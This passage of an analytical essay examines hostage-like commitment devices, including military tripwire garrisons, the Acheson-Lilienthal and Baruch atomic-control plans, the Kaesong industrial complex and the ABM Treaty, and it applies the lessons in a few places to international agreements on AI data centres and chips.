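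In other cases the attacker expects intervention and goes ahead regardless. Before the First World War the French general Ferdinand Foch reportedly told a British colleague that France needed only a single British soldier, and would make sure that he got killed. But Germany's generals already assumed that Britain would fight if they invaded Belgium, so a token British force would only have confirmed what they believed. They cared mainly about when the British army would arrive, and expected it to come too late to save Belgium or France. A large British force already in Belgium might have upset their war plan, which depended on taking the forts around Liège almost at once.

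A patient attacker can use salami tactics, a series of encroachments each too small to trigger a response. It might harass shipping, send in soldiers without insignia, or occupy an unguarded stretch of border. Each time, the defender has to either start a war over something minor or accept the loss.

### When soldiers' deaths led to withdrawal

In October 1983 a suicide bomber in Beirut killed 241 American members of a peacekeeping force. The United States pulled its troops out within four months. After 18 American soldiers died in a battle in Mogadishu in October 1993, President Clinton took only days to announce a date for leaving Somalia.

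In January 1994 an informant in Rwanda warned the commander of the United Nations force there that extremists planned to kill Belgian peacekeepers so that Belgium would go home. In April soldiers of the Rwandan army murdered ten of them, and Belgium withdrew its contingent. Schelling's attacker is supposed to be deterred by expecting that the soldiers' deaths would draw their government into the fight, but the plotters in Rwanda expected the deaths to make Belgium leave.

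None of these troops were there to defend an ally against invasion, and their governments had far less at stake than the United States had in Berlin. But Americans have also accepted losses inflicted by a major power. In October 1941 German submarines attacked two American destroyers, killing 126 men. President Roosevelt ordered no retaliation, there was little public outrage, and naval recruitment fell by 15 per cent.

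Deaths can still change what a government does. DePetris (2024), in *U.S. retaliation for American deaths in Jordan*, notes that Iran-backed militias had attacked American troops in Iraq and Syria more than 150 times since October 2023 without killing anyone. In January 2024 a drone killed three Americans in Jordan, and the United States responded by striking more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, but did not attack Iran itself. The deaths made a large response more likely, but the president still decided how far to go.

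Foreign leaders can choose which of these episodes to draw lessons from. Poast and Reiter quote a Chinese admiral who said in 2018 that the United States feared casualties above all. A leader who believes this will see an American garrison in Taiwan as a reason for Washington to back down.

### What surveys have found

Schelling's second step is partly a testable claim about public opinion. Ward and Musgrave (2018) ran an experiment, described on the politics website Good Authority, with 1,200 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each participant saw five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another. They randomly varied 15 features of the scenarios, including whether American troops were stationed in the victim country, to estimate each feature's effect separately.

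Stationing tens of thousands of troops raised support for intervention by only about three percentage points, and stationing a few thousand had the same effect. An alliance treaty and UN Security Council approval each added about five points. People cared much more about the war's likely outcome and casualties. Support was about 15 points lower if the intervention would probably fail than if it was almost certain to succeed, and about 17 points lower if more than 10,000 American military casualties were expected instead of several hundred.

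The troops in these scenarios were in the victim country, but nobody had attacked them. *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (Musgrave and Ward, 2021) reported two further experiments in which attackers did strike American forces. Support for escalation rose only modestly, and the rise seemed to reflect a wish for revenge more than concern for the country's reputation. Other surveys suggest that deaths can still make it politically harder for a leader to back down. The political scientist Michael Tomz found that when 20 Americans had died in the initial fighting, Americans disapproved more strongly of a president who threatened to expel an invader and then did nothing.

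Survey respondents may react less strongly than they would to real deaths, and a president can ignore public opinion or change it with a speech. A three-point rise in public support also does not mean that r rises by three points. Even so, the results cast doubt on the claim that a tripwire makes intervention almost automatic. An attacker that can make the coming war look long and bloody may lower support by more than the garrison raises it.

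### What the record of US deployments suggests

Statistical studies compare many countries and years, so they depend less on famous cases. Gartzke and Kagotani (2017), in *Being There*, looked at US allies in each year since 1950 and recorded what share of each ally's rivals started a military dispute with it, anything from a threat to a war. For each ally, they measured how much faster US spending on troops there had grown than spending overall. They also measured US forces elsewhere, giving more weight to those closer to the ally.

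Allies with a growing share of US forces on their own soil faced fewer disputes. As this measure rose from its lowest to its highest values, the predicted share of rivals starting a dispute fell from 25 to 9 per cent. Forces near an ally but outside its territory had the opposite effect, raising the predicted share from 13 to 65 per cent. Gartzke and Kagotani argue that nearby forces create uncertainty, because the ally may count on them while its rival suspects that they will stay where they are.

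This supports Schelling less than it might seem to, because the effect of troops on an ally's soil is small for ordinary changes. If the United States doubled its spending on troops in one country and kept other spending constant, the odds of a dispute would drop by only about 9 per cent. Gartzke and Kagotani also think that the troops work by showing how much a government values an ally, since it spends scarce money on that ally instead of another, rather than by forcing a president to act. This mechanism is closer to what Fearon calls sunk costs than to what he calls tied hands.

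At RAND, Frederick and colleagues separated forces by type and reached a different conclusion about location. They found the clearest deterrent effect for heavy ground forces, such as armoured units, stationed near the threatened ally but not necessarily on the front line. They found little evidence that air or naval forces had a deterrent effect. Light ground forces inside the ally's borders were associated with more military disputes, though not with more wars. This last result is directly relevant to tripwires, but it depends heavily on data from Japan.

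The two studies therefore disagree about whether nearby forces help. One measures changes in spending and the other the kinds of forces present, so both may be partly right. The United States also sends troops where it expects trouble, which can make deployments look provocative in either study. Gartzke and Kagotani checked for this and found no evidence of it in their data, though it would be hard to rule out completely.

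Frederick and colleagues also examined roughly two dozen crises since 1946 in which the United States rushed in forces. Just over a quarter of these escalated to major clashes or war, compared with about two-thirds of all international crises. None escalated after the United States sent ground troops. However, the protected countries were no more likely to get what they wanted, and troops usually take too long to arrive to stop a surprise attack.

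Allies often want more than a symbolic force. For *Rethinking Reassurance*, Blankenship and Lin-Greenberg (2018) spoke to former senior policymakers from the Baltic states, who valued having American lives at risk but also wanted weapons that could counter Russian aircraft. The two researchers recommend armed drones and ships with air defences, arguing that Washington would be less tempted to withdraw them in a crisis. In RAND's results, however, mobile forces showed the least deterrent effect, so the forces that reassure an ally may not be the ones that deter its enemy.

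### The case for tripwires

Slack (2018) argues in *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence* that small garrisons can deter attacks even without a nuclear threat behind them, because nationalism is so widespread that any attacker knows what killing another country's soldiers will provoke. The garrison still deters only if its home country can send a larger force after the fighting starts. That force doesn't have to save the garrison, but it must be able to deny the attacker its objective or draw it into a long war.

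Slack uses Cyprus in 1974 to show how a tripwire can fail when the country behind it cannot escalate. Britain had guaranteed the island's independence and kept troops at bases there, but it could not send enough reinforcements to fight Turkey, which invaded in July and extended its conquest in August. France had the means to escalate in Chad. In 1983 it sent about 3,000 troops, drew a line across the desert and told Libya not to cross it. Libyan forces mostly stayed north of the line but kept the territory they held there. Slack concedes that tripwires prevent conventional war better than they prevent other kinds of aggression, because a determined attacker will turn to methods that do not set them off.

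Slack's second condition addresses much of the criticism based on Korea, where Stalin expected to win before a second force could arrive. It also makes tripwires more expensive, because the owner of even a small garrison must pay for an army that can follow it, the ships and aircraft to move that army, and the ports and airfields to receive it. The surveys make Slack's first condition look weaker, since nationalism does not seem to produce a reliable demand for war when people expect it to go badly.

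Another argument for tripwires is that they are hard to remove. *What's in a Tripwire* (Work 2022) reports that American policymakers have wanted to reduce their forces in Korea ever since the first troops arrived, but presidents who tried ran into delays. The force numbers roughly 28,500 soldiers, and 63 per cent of Americans support long-term bases there, according to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans See Negative Consequences of US Troop Withdrawal from South Korea*. A president who wants to abandon an ally may find it easier to ignore a treaty than to bring such a force home. *Untied Hands* (Reiter 2025) argues that governments keep their options open, but the delays in Korea suggest that they are less free to do so in peacetime.

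A garrison also needs the host country's consent. Pew Research Center's *How South Koreans view their relationship with the US* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of South Koreans had an unfavourable opinion of the United States that spring, up from 39 per cent a year earlier. Pew ran the survey before President Trump called for smaller joint military exercises. South Koreans can dislike the United States and still want its troops, but the garrison's future depends on politics in both countries.

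### NATO's forces in the Baltic states

The largest current experiment with tripwires is in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, where NATO has kept multinational battlegroups since 2017. *Visibility, Vulnerability, and First-Mover Incentives* (Stijnman, 2026) puts each battlegroup at 1,000 to 1,500 troops and says NATO plans to expand them to brigades of 3,000 to 5,000. In a RAND war game published in 2016, Russian forces reached the outskirts of Tallinn and Riga, the Estonian and Latvian capitals, in about 60 hours.

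Stijnman, a Dutch army officer, thinks even brigades would be too small to stop an invasion, and that the war in Ukraine has made them more vulnerable. Drones and other sensors can now find a unit almost anywhere near the front, and the time from detection to attack has shrunk from days to minutes. A visible force close to the border therefore gives Russia an attractive target for a first strike, while a defensive alliance like NATO is unlikely to shoot first. Stijnman would spread out weapons that are harder to detect and keep a limited number of people near the border.

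Schelling's garrison was there to die, so vulnerability is not a defect in a pure tripwire. But NATO also expects its forward troops to survive until reinforcements arrive. If Russia could destroy them in the first hours, it might be able to present the alliance with a fait accompli. The battlegroups' mixed nationality may help, because an attack could kill soldiers from several countries and give each government a reason to respond.

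Russia might not need to attack the garrisons. The Belfer Center (2026), a research centre at Harvard, considers two scenarios most dangerous. One is a large offensive through the Suwałki Gap, the strip of land linking Lithuania to Poland. The other begins with sabotage and similar harassment and ends with Russia seizing a small piece of territory. If President Putin mainly wants to split NATO, as the Belfer Center believes, seizing a few empty villages might be enough, provided that the allies disagreed about whether to fight for them. New Eastern Europe (2025), a magazine on the region, questions whether people in Western Europe or the United States would support a war for a small country they could not find on a map.

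The second force that Slack considers essential is also uncertain. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) warns that the Baltic states' new defence plans will take years to carry out. It expects that the larger European countries would concentrate on gaps in their own defences if American protection disappeared. The battlegroups would still be there, but Russia would have less to fear from the forces that would follow them.

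### When a tripwire adds something

A tripwire can help when the attacker must fight the garrison to get what it wants. West Berlin met this condition unusually well in the case of an invasion, because the city was small and the garrison was inside it. Long borders and remote islands do not meet it, since an attacker can often go around the troops or capture them alive. A few hundred soldiers also offer no protection against a blockade unless their government is prepared to break it.

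The attacker must also be unsure whether the defender will intervene. The Berlin garrison would have been unnecessary if Soviet leaders had been certain that the United States would fight for the city, and the prospect of a few thousand deaths might not have changed their minds if they had been certain that it would not. Troops probably matter most between these extremes, when the defender already has a strong interest in the ally and their presence makes that interest harder to deny. When the war might turn nuclear, troops can matter even if they change r only slightly.

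Intervention must also still be useful after the attacker has moved. A defender can ensure this by keeping heavy forces close by, or by making the forward force large enough to slow an advance, though it is then more than a tripwire. Inspectors posted at a data centre would have the same limitation, because a raid that seized the chips could leave their government with hostages to recover and no quick way to get the chips back.

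## Industrial plants placed on a rival's soil, 1946 to 2020

A state can also put factories within another state's reach. Seizing a factory causes less outrage than killing soldiers, and the factory may still be useful to whoever takes it. American officials proposed such an arrangement for atomic plants in 1946, and South Korean companies began making pots and clothes under a similar one in 2004.

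### The Acheson-Lilienthal plan

At the start of 1946 the United States had the world's only atomic bombs, and the United Nations had just created a commission to discuss how to control them. Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, chaired the committee that prepared the American position. It turned to five consultants led by David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. They included J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who had directed the laboratory that built the bomb. The consultants set out what became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal plan in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946).

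The consultants first studied inspection and concluded that it would fail on its own. A reactor that generates power can also make plutonium for bombs, so inspectors would have to work out how its owner meant to use the plutonium. A single uranium enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to check people as well as instruments. Good engineers would not want such dreary work, and an agency that only inspected would soon fall behind the technology.

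They therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would control the world's uranium and thorium, run every enrichment plant and plutonium reactor, and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries could still use radioactive tracers, run small research reactors and, under licence, generate power with material leased from the Authority. Anyone else who opened a uranium mine would be breaking the rules, whatever the uranium was for, because, as the consultants wrote, "it is not the motive but the operation which is illegal". This would have made violations much easier to detect, raising p.

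But any country that hosted the Authority's plants might seize them. The existing plants were all in the United States, so other countries could rely only on American good intentions. The consultants wanted the Authority's charter to provide for a "strategic balance" of plants and stockpiles around the world, so that if one country seized the plants on its soil, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. They relied on this balance to protect the plants, since they did not expect to defend them by force and thought a United Nations guard could be little more than a token.

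A seizure would also be an unmistakable warning. Barnard and colleagues estimated that the country would need a year or more to make enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war, if the Authority had kept its stockpiles small and designed its plants with the danger of seizure in mind. Other countries could use that time to arm themselves.

The plants were not hostages in the usual sense, because a country that seized one would not forfeit anything it had pledged. The plan worked mainly by reducing G, the gain from breach, since a country that broke the agreement would start an arms race against rivals with comparable equipment. It needed rivals only to protect themselves, which is much safer to count on than their willingness to carry out a painful punishment.

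The balance had weaknesses, though. A country planning a seizure could choose the date and prepare in secret. Countries with no plant would depend on those that had one. If the system collapsed, several countries would have the means to make bombs, where before only one had. The consultants accepted that their plan would speed up the end of the American monopoly, which they expected to fade within five to twenty years anyway.

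They also put some faith in "denaturing", adding something to uranium-235 or plutonium to make it unsuitable for bombs. They admitted that a country could reverse the process with enough skill and a fairly large plant. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) write in *International Control of Powerful Technology* that denaturing was not technically possible, although people believed in it at the time. Their claim is truer of plutonium than of uranium-235, which engineers can dilute with ordinary uranium so that a thief has to enrich it again. The year of warning therefore depended partly on a safeguard weaker than it looked.

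### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946) kept the Authority and the worldwide spread of plants but made punishment central. Seizing a plant would be one of five offences with penalties fixed in advance, and none of the five great powers could use its Security Council veto to protect a violator. The Carnegie Endowment notes that automatic punishment went much further than Acheson and Lilienthal had recommended.

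Baruch warned that a country might produce a bomb within 12 months of seizing a plant, or much sooner if it had prepared in secret. Although he thought nobody would start a war with only one bomb, he did not want the Security Council to spend those months arguing.

Removing the veto probably did little to raise q, the chance that someone would carry out the penalty, although Baruch expected it to do more. Acheson and the columnist Walter Lippmann pointed out that if the control system broke down, cooperation in the United Nations would too, and a veto would hardly matter. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, argued that if any country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they thought necessary, including by going to war. But no voting rule could force them to respond. Removing the veto also gave Moscow an obvious reason to object.

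The order of the steps was another problem. As Zaidi and Dafoe explain, the plan began with a survey of Soviet uranium, when the United States would have given up very little. The Americans could have learned what they wanted to know and then withdrawn. Wallace compared this to asking the Soviet Union to show its only two cards before the United States decided whether to go on playing. Baruch was not solely to blame, since the Acheson-Lilienthal plan also started with raw materials and promised Americans that they would still have the plants on their own soil if the transition broke down.

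### Why the Soviet Union refused

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed banning atomic weapons and destroying all stockpiles within three months. Each country would punish violations under its own laws, and the veto would stay. OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Department of Energy, explains that the United States would not give up its bombs without adequate controls while it was demobilising its army and Soviet troops seemed to threaten Europe.

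The United Nations commission adopted Baruch's plan by ten votes to none on 30 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss 1946, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*). The Soviet Union could still block the plan in the Security Council, and it had effectively failed by early 1947.

Soviet officials had reasons not to want the Authority's plants in their country. A parliamentary paper held by the National Library of New Zealand records that Andrei Vyshinsky, another Soviet delegate, objected in a later debate that international ownership would deny states their sovereignty and let the control body paralyse a country's economy. He also feared that its inspectors would give American commanders a complete map of military targets in the Soviet Union. The British delegate Hector McNeil answered, correctly, that international cooperation always involved giving up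 some sovereignty, but this did not address the fear of spying. The Americans were offering the Soviet Union a plant that it could seize in an emergency, but until then the foreigners who came with it could spy on the country.

A better offer might still have failed. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, Stalin had launched a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. In November 1946 he approved a Soviet proposal for permanent international inspection, so he did not publicly reject every form of control. Four decades later, though, Gromyko was certain that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe likewise think that better negotiating would probably not have saved the plan. The Authority was never created, so nobody found out whether a balance of plants would have prevented seizures.

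### The factories at Kaesong

In 2000 the South Korean conglomerate Hyundai agreed with North Korea to develop an industrial park at Kaesong, just north of the border. South Korean companies supplied the capital, machinery and materials, and electricity came from the South. North Korea leased the land for 50 years and supplied the workers. The first factory shipped kitchen pots in December 2004.

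By 2015 about 125 South Korean firms employed about 54,000 North Koreans at the Kaesong Industrial Complex, and annual output had grown from about $15 million in 2005 to more than $500 million. Most of the firms were small manufacturers of clothing, shoes and parts. The monthly minimum wage had risen from $50 to about $74. The firms paid wages in dollars to a North Korean agency, which kept a share and paid the workers in local currency and vouchers. The South Korean government estimated that the North received about $120 million in 2015.

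North Korea was the first to halt work at the Kaesong complex. In April 2013, two months after its third nuclear test and during joint U.S.-South Korean military exercises, it barred South Koreans from entering and then withdrew its workers. South Korea brought its last people home in early May. The factories reopened in September, after the two governments promised to keep them running regardless of relations between them.

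North Korea tested another nuclear device in January 2016 and launched a long-range rocket on 7 February. Three days later President Park Geun-hye's government in Seoul announced it was closing the complex, saying the wages paid there were helping to pay for such weapons. On 11 February the North expelled the remaining South Koreans, froze the firms' assets and put the area under military control. The South cut off the complex's electricity that night.

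In September 2018, during a period of better relations, the two governments opened a liaison office, a kind of embassy, in the complex. The office's South Korean staff left in January 2020 because of the pandemic. On 16 June North Korea blew up the empty building, after complaining that defectors in the South were sending propaganda leaflets over the border.

### Who was hostage to whom

Each side could take something from the other. The North could seize the South's factories and detain the several hundred South Korean managers and engineers who were on site on a normal day. In 2009 it held a Hyundai employee for more than four months, accusing him of criticising its political system. The South could stop the wages by withdrawing its firms or cutting off the power.

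The factories belonged to private firms that had no say in either government's military policy. After the closure, the South Korean government recognised losses of roughly $700 million and compensated the firms for much of this. In 2022 the country's Constitutional Court rejected the firms' complaint that the closure had violated their property rights. The compensation was fair to the firms, but it spread the loss across all South Korean taxpayers, few of whom would have noticed it. An asset may therefore be worth a great deal to its owner but give the owner's government little reason to keep a promise.

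The promise the complex was meant to secure is also unclear. The agreements that created it did not require the North to stop developing nuclear weapons. South Korean leaders hoped that trade would gradually make the North more open and less hostile, but nobody had written down which act would make North Korea lose its wages from the complex. In 2013 the two governments did make an explicit promise, to keep the factories open regardless of political events. This suited the investors, who needed protection from another shutdown, but it undermined the complex's use as a hostage because it implied that a nuclear test should not lead to closure.

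### Why the weapons programme continued

Kaesong's wages of $120 million a year came to less than half of one per cent of North Korea's economy, by South Korean estimates. The North's leaders saw nuclear weapons as protection against invasion and overthrow, and would probably have given up much more than Kaesong to keep them. H was therefore far smaller than G in the inequality.

They also had little reason to expect forfeiture. The complex stayed open after the nuclear tests of 2006, 2009 and 2013, except during a shutdown by the North itself. In March 2010 the South Korean warship *Cheonan* sank, killing 46 sailors. An international investigation blamed a North Korean torpedo, and Seoul banned nearly all trade with the North but exempted Kaesong. By 2016 the North could reasonably have estimated that q was close to zero.

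Once Seoul imposed the penalty, it had nothing left at Kaesong to threaten. North Korea carried out two more nuclear tests by September 2017 and successfully tested an intercontinental missile. If Seoul was right about where the wages went, the complex may even have helped fund the weapons programme. A South Korean minister said in 2016 that about 70 per cent of the money had gone to the ruling party and its weapons, but he soon admitted he had no firm proof, and a panel appointed by the next government found no solid evidence either.

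### Did Kaesong reduce border incidents?

Supporters of the complex argue that it made the border safer even though it did not stop the North from building nuclear weapons. It lay on one of the main invasion routes to Seoul, and South Korean officials said the North had moved troops and artillery several kilometres back to make room for it. The road and railway across the border also required regular contact between the two armies.

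The factories also kept operating through some serious crises, though Seoul restricted access. In November 2010 North Korea shelled the South Korean island of Yeonpyeong, killing four people, and in August 2015 the two sides exchanged artillery fire after landmines maimed two South Korean soldiers. On this view, both governments wanted to protect the complex and so had a reason to keep each crisis short. The day after the demolition in 2020, the North Korean army announced plans to send troops back to Kaesong, which suggests that the complex had kept them away. Kim Jong Un suspended the plans a week later.

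The effect was limited, since people died in clashes while the complex was open. Several of the worst incidents happened at sea or on islands to the west, where there was no shared factory to protect. Washington and Seoul had other reasons to avoid escalation, above all the thousands of North Korean guns within range of Seoul. Kaesong probably made its own stretch of the border quieter, but there is no good evidence that it reduced attacks overall.

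The Kaesong industrial complex may have restrained the South more than the North. Any South Korean government considering retaliation had to think about its citizens there, and in 2013 its defence minister said the army had plans to rescue them if necessary. The North had no comparable group in the South.

### When a host will seize a plant

North Korea could have taken the factories at any time after 2004, but it waited until Seoul had announced the closure. A simple calculation suggests why. Suppose the host earns W a year while the plant runs normally and expects this to last another T years. If the plant is worth S to the host after a seizure, the host does better to leave it alone as long as

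W × T > S.

This ignores any discount for later income. With W at $120 million, if the seized factories were worth $300 million to North Korea, it would leave them alone as long as it expected more than two and a half more years of wages. When Seoul closed the complex, T fell to zero and the North had no reason to leave the factories alone. It had behaved similarly at Mount Kumgang, a resort Hyundai had built on the North's east coast. The South stopped the tours in 2008 after a North Korean soldier shot a tourist, and in 2010, with the income gone, the North began seizing the property.

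An owner can therefore protect a plant from expropriation by making sure the host earns more from leaving it alone than from seizing it. The protection disappears if the owner stops paying the host in order to punish it for something else. South Korea relied on wages to protect its factories, so it could not withhold those wages to punish the nuclear test without giving up that protection.

S depends on who can operate the plant without its owner. Kaesong's factories needed imported materials, foreign customers and Southern electricity, and they lost all three in 2016. But North Korean workers had run the machines for years. By 2017 some of the clothing factories were reportedly operating again, and South Korea later accused the North of using dozens of them without permission. If Southern staff had done all the skilled work, the machines would have been less useful, but the complex would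 also have employed fewer North Koreans and paid the North less.

An atomic plant was more dangerous in the wrong hands than a data centre, but the consultants of 1946 thought a country that seized one would need a year to turn it into an arsenal. A data centre might give much less warning, because a host with electricity, working chips and a way past the access controls could start running its own AI models almost at once. This matters for the proposals to build neutral data centres, or to put data centres in Mongolia and Canada. Chips that stop working without regular authorisation from abroad would lower S, but the owner could then shut the data centre down even if the host had kept the agreement.

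## Cities left undefended as mutual hostages, 1960s to 2002

South Korea had to build factories at Kaesong before North Korea could seize them, but long-range bombers and missiles let a government threaten another country's people without moving anyone. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) compared the nuclear standoff to the ancient exchange of hostages. Each superpower could kill the other's civilians, which amounted to a tacit agreement not to attack, backed by "a total exchange of all conceivable hostages". He admitted that the two countries might not want to pledge so many people, but he thought that enemies with no court to enforce their bargains might have no other way to make one.

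The undefended cities secured only the promise not to launch an all-out attack. The superpowers still armed opposite sides in Vietnam and Afghanistan, because neither government would risk its own cities to punish something so much smaller.

### When striking first gains nothing

When each side can destroy the other, the nuclear balance is stable only if each could still retaliate after being struck first. Schelling illustrates this with two gunfighters in the Old West. Either can kill the other, but the one who shoots first will probably survive, so each has a reason to shoot early, especially if he suspects the other of thinking the same way. If both were sure to live long enough to shoot back accurately, neither would gain by shooting first.

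This condition can be written as an inequality. Suppose a country has N missiles, a fraction s of them would survive the enemy's best first strike, and the enemy's defences would stop a fraction d of those launched in reply. If R missiles reaching their targets would make the attack a bad bargain for the enemy, the country can deter it as long as

N × s × (1 − d) ≥ R.

The balance is stable when each country could still land enough missiles to deter the other after absorbing a first strike, and both know it. Suppose a country has 1,000 missiles, 20 per cent of them would survive a first strike, and deterrence requires 100 to reach their targets. If the enemy has no defences, 200 would arrive, which is enough. If the enemy could intercept 60 per cent of those, only 80 would arrive and the deterrent would fail.

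A hostage secures a promise only if the state that gave it cannot rescue it by breaking the promise. Proposals to expose data centres, including those modelled on nuclear deterrence such as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), must meet this condition too. A state would have little to lose if its breach could include disabling its rival's means of retaliation or moving its own chips out of reach.

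Meeting the condition means protecting weapons and leaving people exposed. Schelling thought the safest missile was one that could destroy a city but not another missile, since its owner gained nothing by firing it first. He also agreed with the strategist Bernard Brodie that very dirty bombs might be useful, because if only a few bombs survived an attack, each would have to be as frightening as possible. More frightening bombs mean a lower R in the inequality.

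The strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1959) that deterrence had stringent requirements. Many people in the 1950s had assumed that nuclear weapons on both sides were enough to prevent war. Schelling calculated that 200 bombers safe from attack are worth as much as 2,000 that each have a 10 per cent chance of surviving.

He also showed that larger arsenals could be more stable than smaller ones. Suppose a country needs 100 missiles left after an attack, and each incoming missile has an even chance of destroying its target. To leave fewer than 100, the attacker must fire just over 200 missiles if the country starts with 200 (one per target), more than 800 if it starts with 400 (two per target), and more than 2,400 if it starts with 800 (three per target). An attacker with an equal arsenal therefore falls further short as both arsenals grow. But the calculation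 assumes one warhead per missile. In the 1970s both countries began fitting several, so a single missile could threaten several silos and striking first became more attractive again.

Missile submarines were the weapons most likely to survive a first strike, because an enemy could not easily find them. Schelling wanted the US Navy to search hard for ways to detect submarines, but he hoped that none existed, because a Soviet government confident in its own submarines would have less reason to strike first in a panic.

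This complicates verification, because inspectors who always knew where a country's missiles were would also be telling the enemy where to aim. Hurricane winds once immobilised a very large share of the B-36 bombers, then America's main means of retaliation, and constant Soviet inspection could have revealed the best week to attack. Although more inspection makes a promise safer in most agreements, too much of it here could increase the gain from breaking the promise.

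A government whose cities were already in ruins would have gained little by retaliating, just as King Stephen would have gained little by killing John Marshal's son. But, as in Berlin, the attacker stood to lose so much that even a slim chance of retaliation might be enough to deter an attack.

### Why defending cities seemed dangerous

During the 1960s both superpowers worked on anti-ballistic missiles (ABMs), interceptors meant to destroy incoming warheads. Although defensive, these systems could make striking first more attractive, because a defence too weak to stop a full attack might still stop retaliation by a weakened force. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles and enough interceptors to stop 100. Neither could survive an attack by the other's full force. But if one side struck first and destroyed 900 of the other's missiles, its interceptors could stop the remaining 100.

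The other side would see this too, and might plan to fire sooner in a crisis or build more missiles to overwhelm the interceptors. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2017) gives the risk of such a buildup as a reason for limiting defences. Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, argued for limits to the Soviet premier Alexei Kosygin at a summit in New Jersey in 1967. By McNamara's later account, Kosygin was furious and insisted that defence was moral and offence immoral. The Soviet government still agreed to limits within five years.

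### The ABM Treaty of 1972

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* in Moscow on 26 May 1972. Each country promised not to build a defence of its whole territory. It could keep two sites, one around its capital and one around a field of intercontinental missiles, each with at most 100 interceptors and 100 launchers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Treaty on the Limitation of Anti-Ballistic Missile Systems* explains that the sites had to be at least 1,300 kilometres apart so that they could not grow into a regional shield. Both countries already had well over a thousand long-range missiles, so 200 interceptors could not have saved either from a full attack.

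Much of the treaty was meant to prevent a sudden expansion of these defences. It banned interceptors based at sea, in the air, in space or on vehicles, as well as launchers that could reload rapidly. Neither side could upgrade its anti-aircraft missiles to shoot down ballistic ones. New early-warning radars had to be at the edge of the country and face outwards, because a large radar in the interior could help guide interceptors.

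In a protocol signed in July 1974, the two governments cut the allowance to one site each. The Soviet Union kept its system around Moscow, and the United States chose a missile field near Grand Forks, North Dakota. The American choice fitted Schelling's reasoning better, since defending silos raises s, the share of weapons that survive, without shielding a population from retaliation. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty at a Glance*, the United States activated its site in October 1975 and shut it down only months later, partly because of its running costs.

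Each side checked the other with its own satellites and other "national technical means". Both promised not to interfere with these or hide forbidden work from them, and they set up a joint commission to discuss suspicious activity. In 1983 American satellites spotted a radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, far from any border. The Soviet government said it was for tracking spacecraft, but in 1989 admitted that the radar broke the treaty and agreed to dismantle it. Satellites could give plenty of warning of this kind of breach because such a radar is enormous and takes years to build.

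It is doubtful how much the treaty added to the cities' exposure. Neither country knew how to build a defence that could protect its cities from thousands of warheads, so each mainly gave up trying to build one. Feiveson, Ullman and von Hippel (1985) argued that the superpowers would have remained each other's hostages without the treaty. According to its preamble, the two countries also expected limits on defences to help curb the race in offensive weapons. Feiveson and colleagues complained that by 1985 the two arsenals still contained tens of thousands of these weapons. The treaty may have prevented an even larger build-up, but nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

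### Why the United States withdrew

In 1983 President Reagan proposed making nuclear weapons obsolete by developing defences against them. Feiveson and colleagues thought this technologically impossible and expected the attempt to start an unrestrained race between offence and defence. The ABM Treaty survived Reagan's programme and the break-up of the Soviet Union. It had no end date, but either side could leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had endangered its supreme interests.

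George W. Bush gave notice of the US withdrawal from the ABM Treaty on 13 December 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. In *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty*, Bush (2001) said the greatest threats to the United States and Russia now came from terrorists and "rogue states", not from each other. The diplomatic note, reprinted in the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty*, added that several states were developing long-range missiles and that the Soviet Union no longer existed. The withdrawal took effect on 13 June 2002.

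These reasons point to a weakness in promises between two parties to remain exposed. The United States had agreed to leave its cities open to Soviet missiles, but the same rules left them open to every other country's. Once Washington worried more about a third country than about Moscow, the bargain's risks seemed to outweigh its benefits.

The United States also lost little by leaving the ABM Treaty. Boese's *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* reports that Vladimir Putin called the decision mistaken but said it did not threaten Russia. Russia still had thousands of warheads, far more than the planned defences could stop, so American cities remained exposed to a Russian attack. In 2018 Putin cited the withdrawal when he presented several new weapons designed to get past American defences. Critics of missile defence had predicted this, although he might have wanted the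 weapons anyway.

### Proposals to exchange citizens

Some people wanted the superpowers to exchange actual hostages. In 1963 Stephen James, a former advertising man from New York, travelled to Moscow with a plan for "peace hostages". Relatives of senior officials in each country would live and work in the other for at least a year, according to *American's Plan* (1963), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. Governor Nelson Rockefeller's daughter and son-in-law had already agreed to go.

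The anthropologist J. Kenneth Smail revived the idea in 1982 by proposing a "reciprocal hostage exchange programme", which he developed in articles over the following years. Smail called the participants "emissaries of trust" and hoped their presence would build confidence between the two countries as well as deter an attack. He later described them as volunteers.

Others suggested much larger exchanges. Pressman, in *Peace 2010*, proposed that the two countries swap their entire second-year college classes every year, about a million students each way. Riekover (1984), in *Soviet-American exchange urged*, preferred subsidised tourism. At $2,000 a trip, half of America's military budget would pay for a quarter of its population to spend two weeks in the Soviet Union each year, with some two million Americans there at any time.

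All these schemes had an advantage over the hostage treaties of earlier centuries, because the holder would never have to decide to kill anyone. A Soviet missile fired at New York would kill the Soviet citizens living there, so the attacker would inflict the penalty on itself by breaking its promise. q would therefore be close to one even without any threat of revenge.

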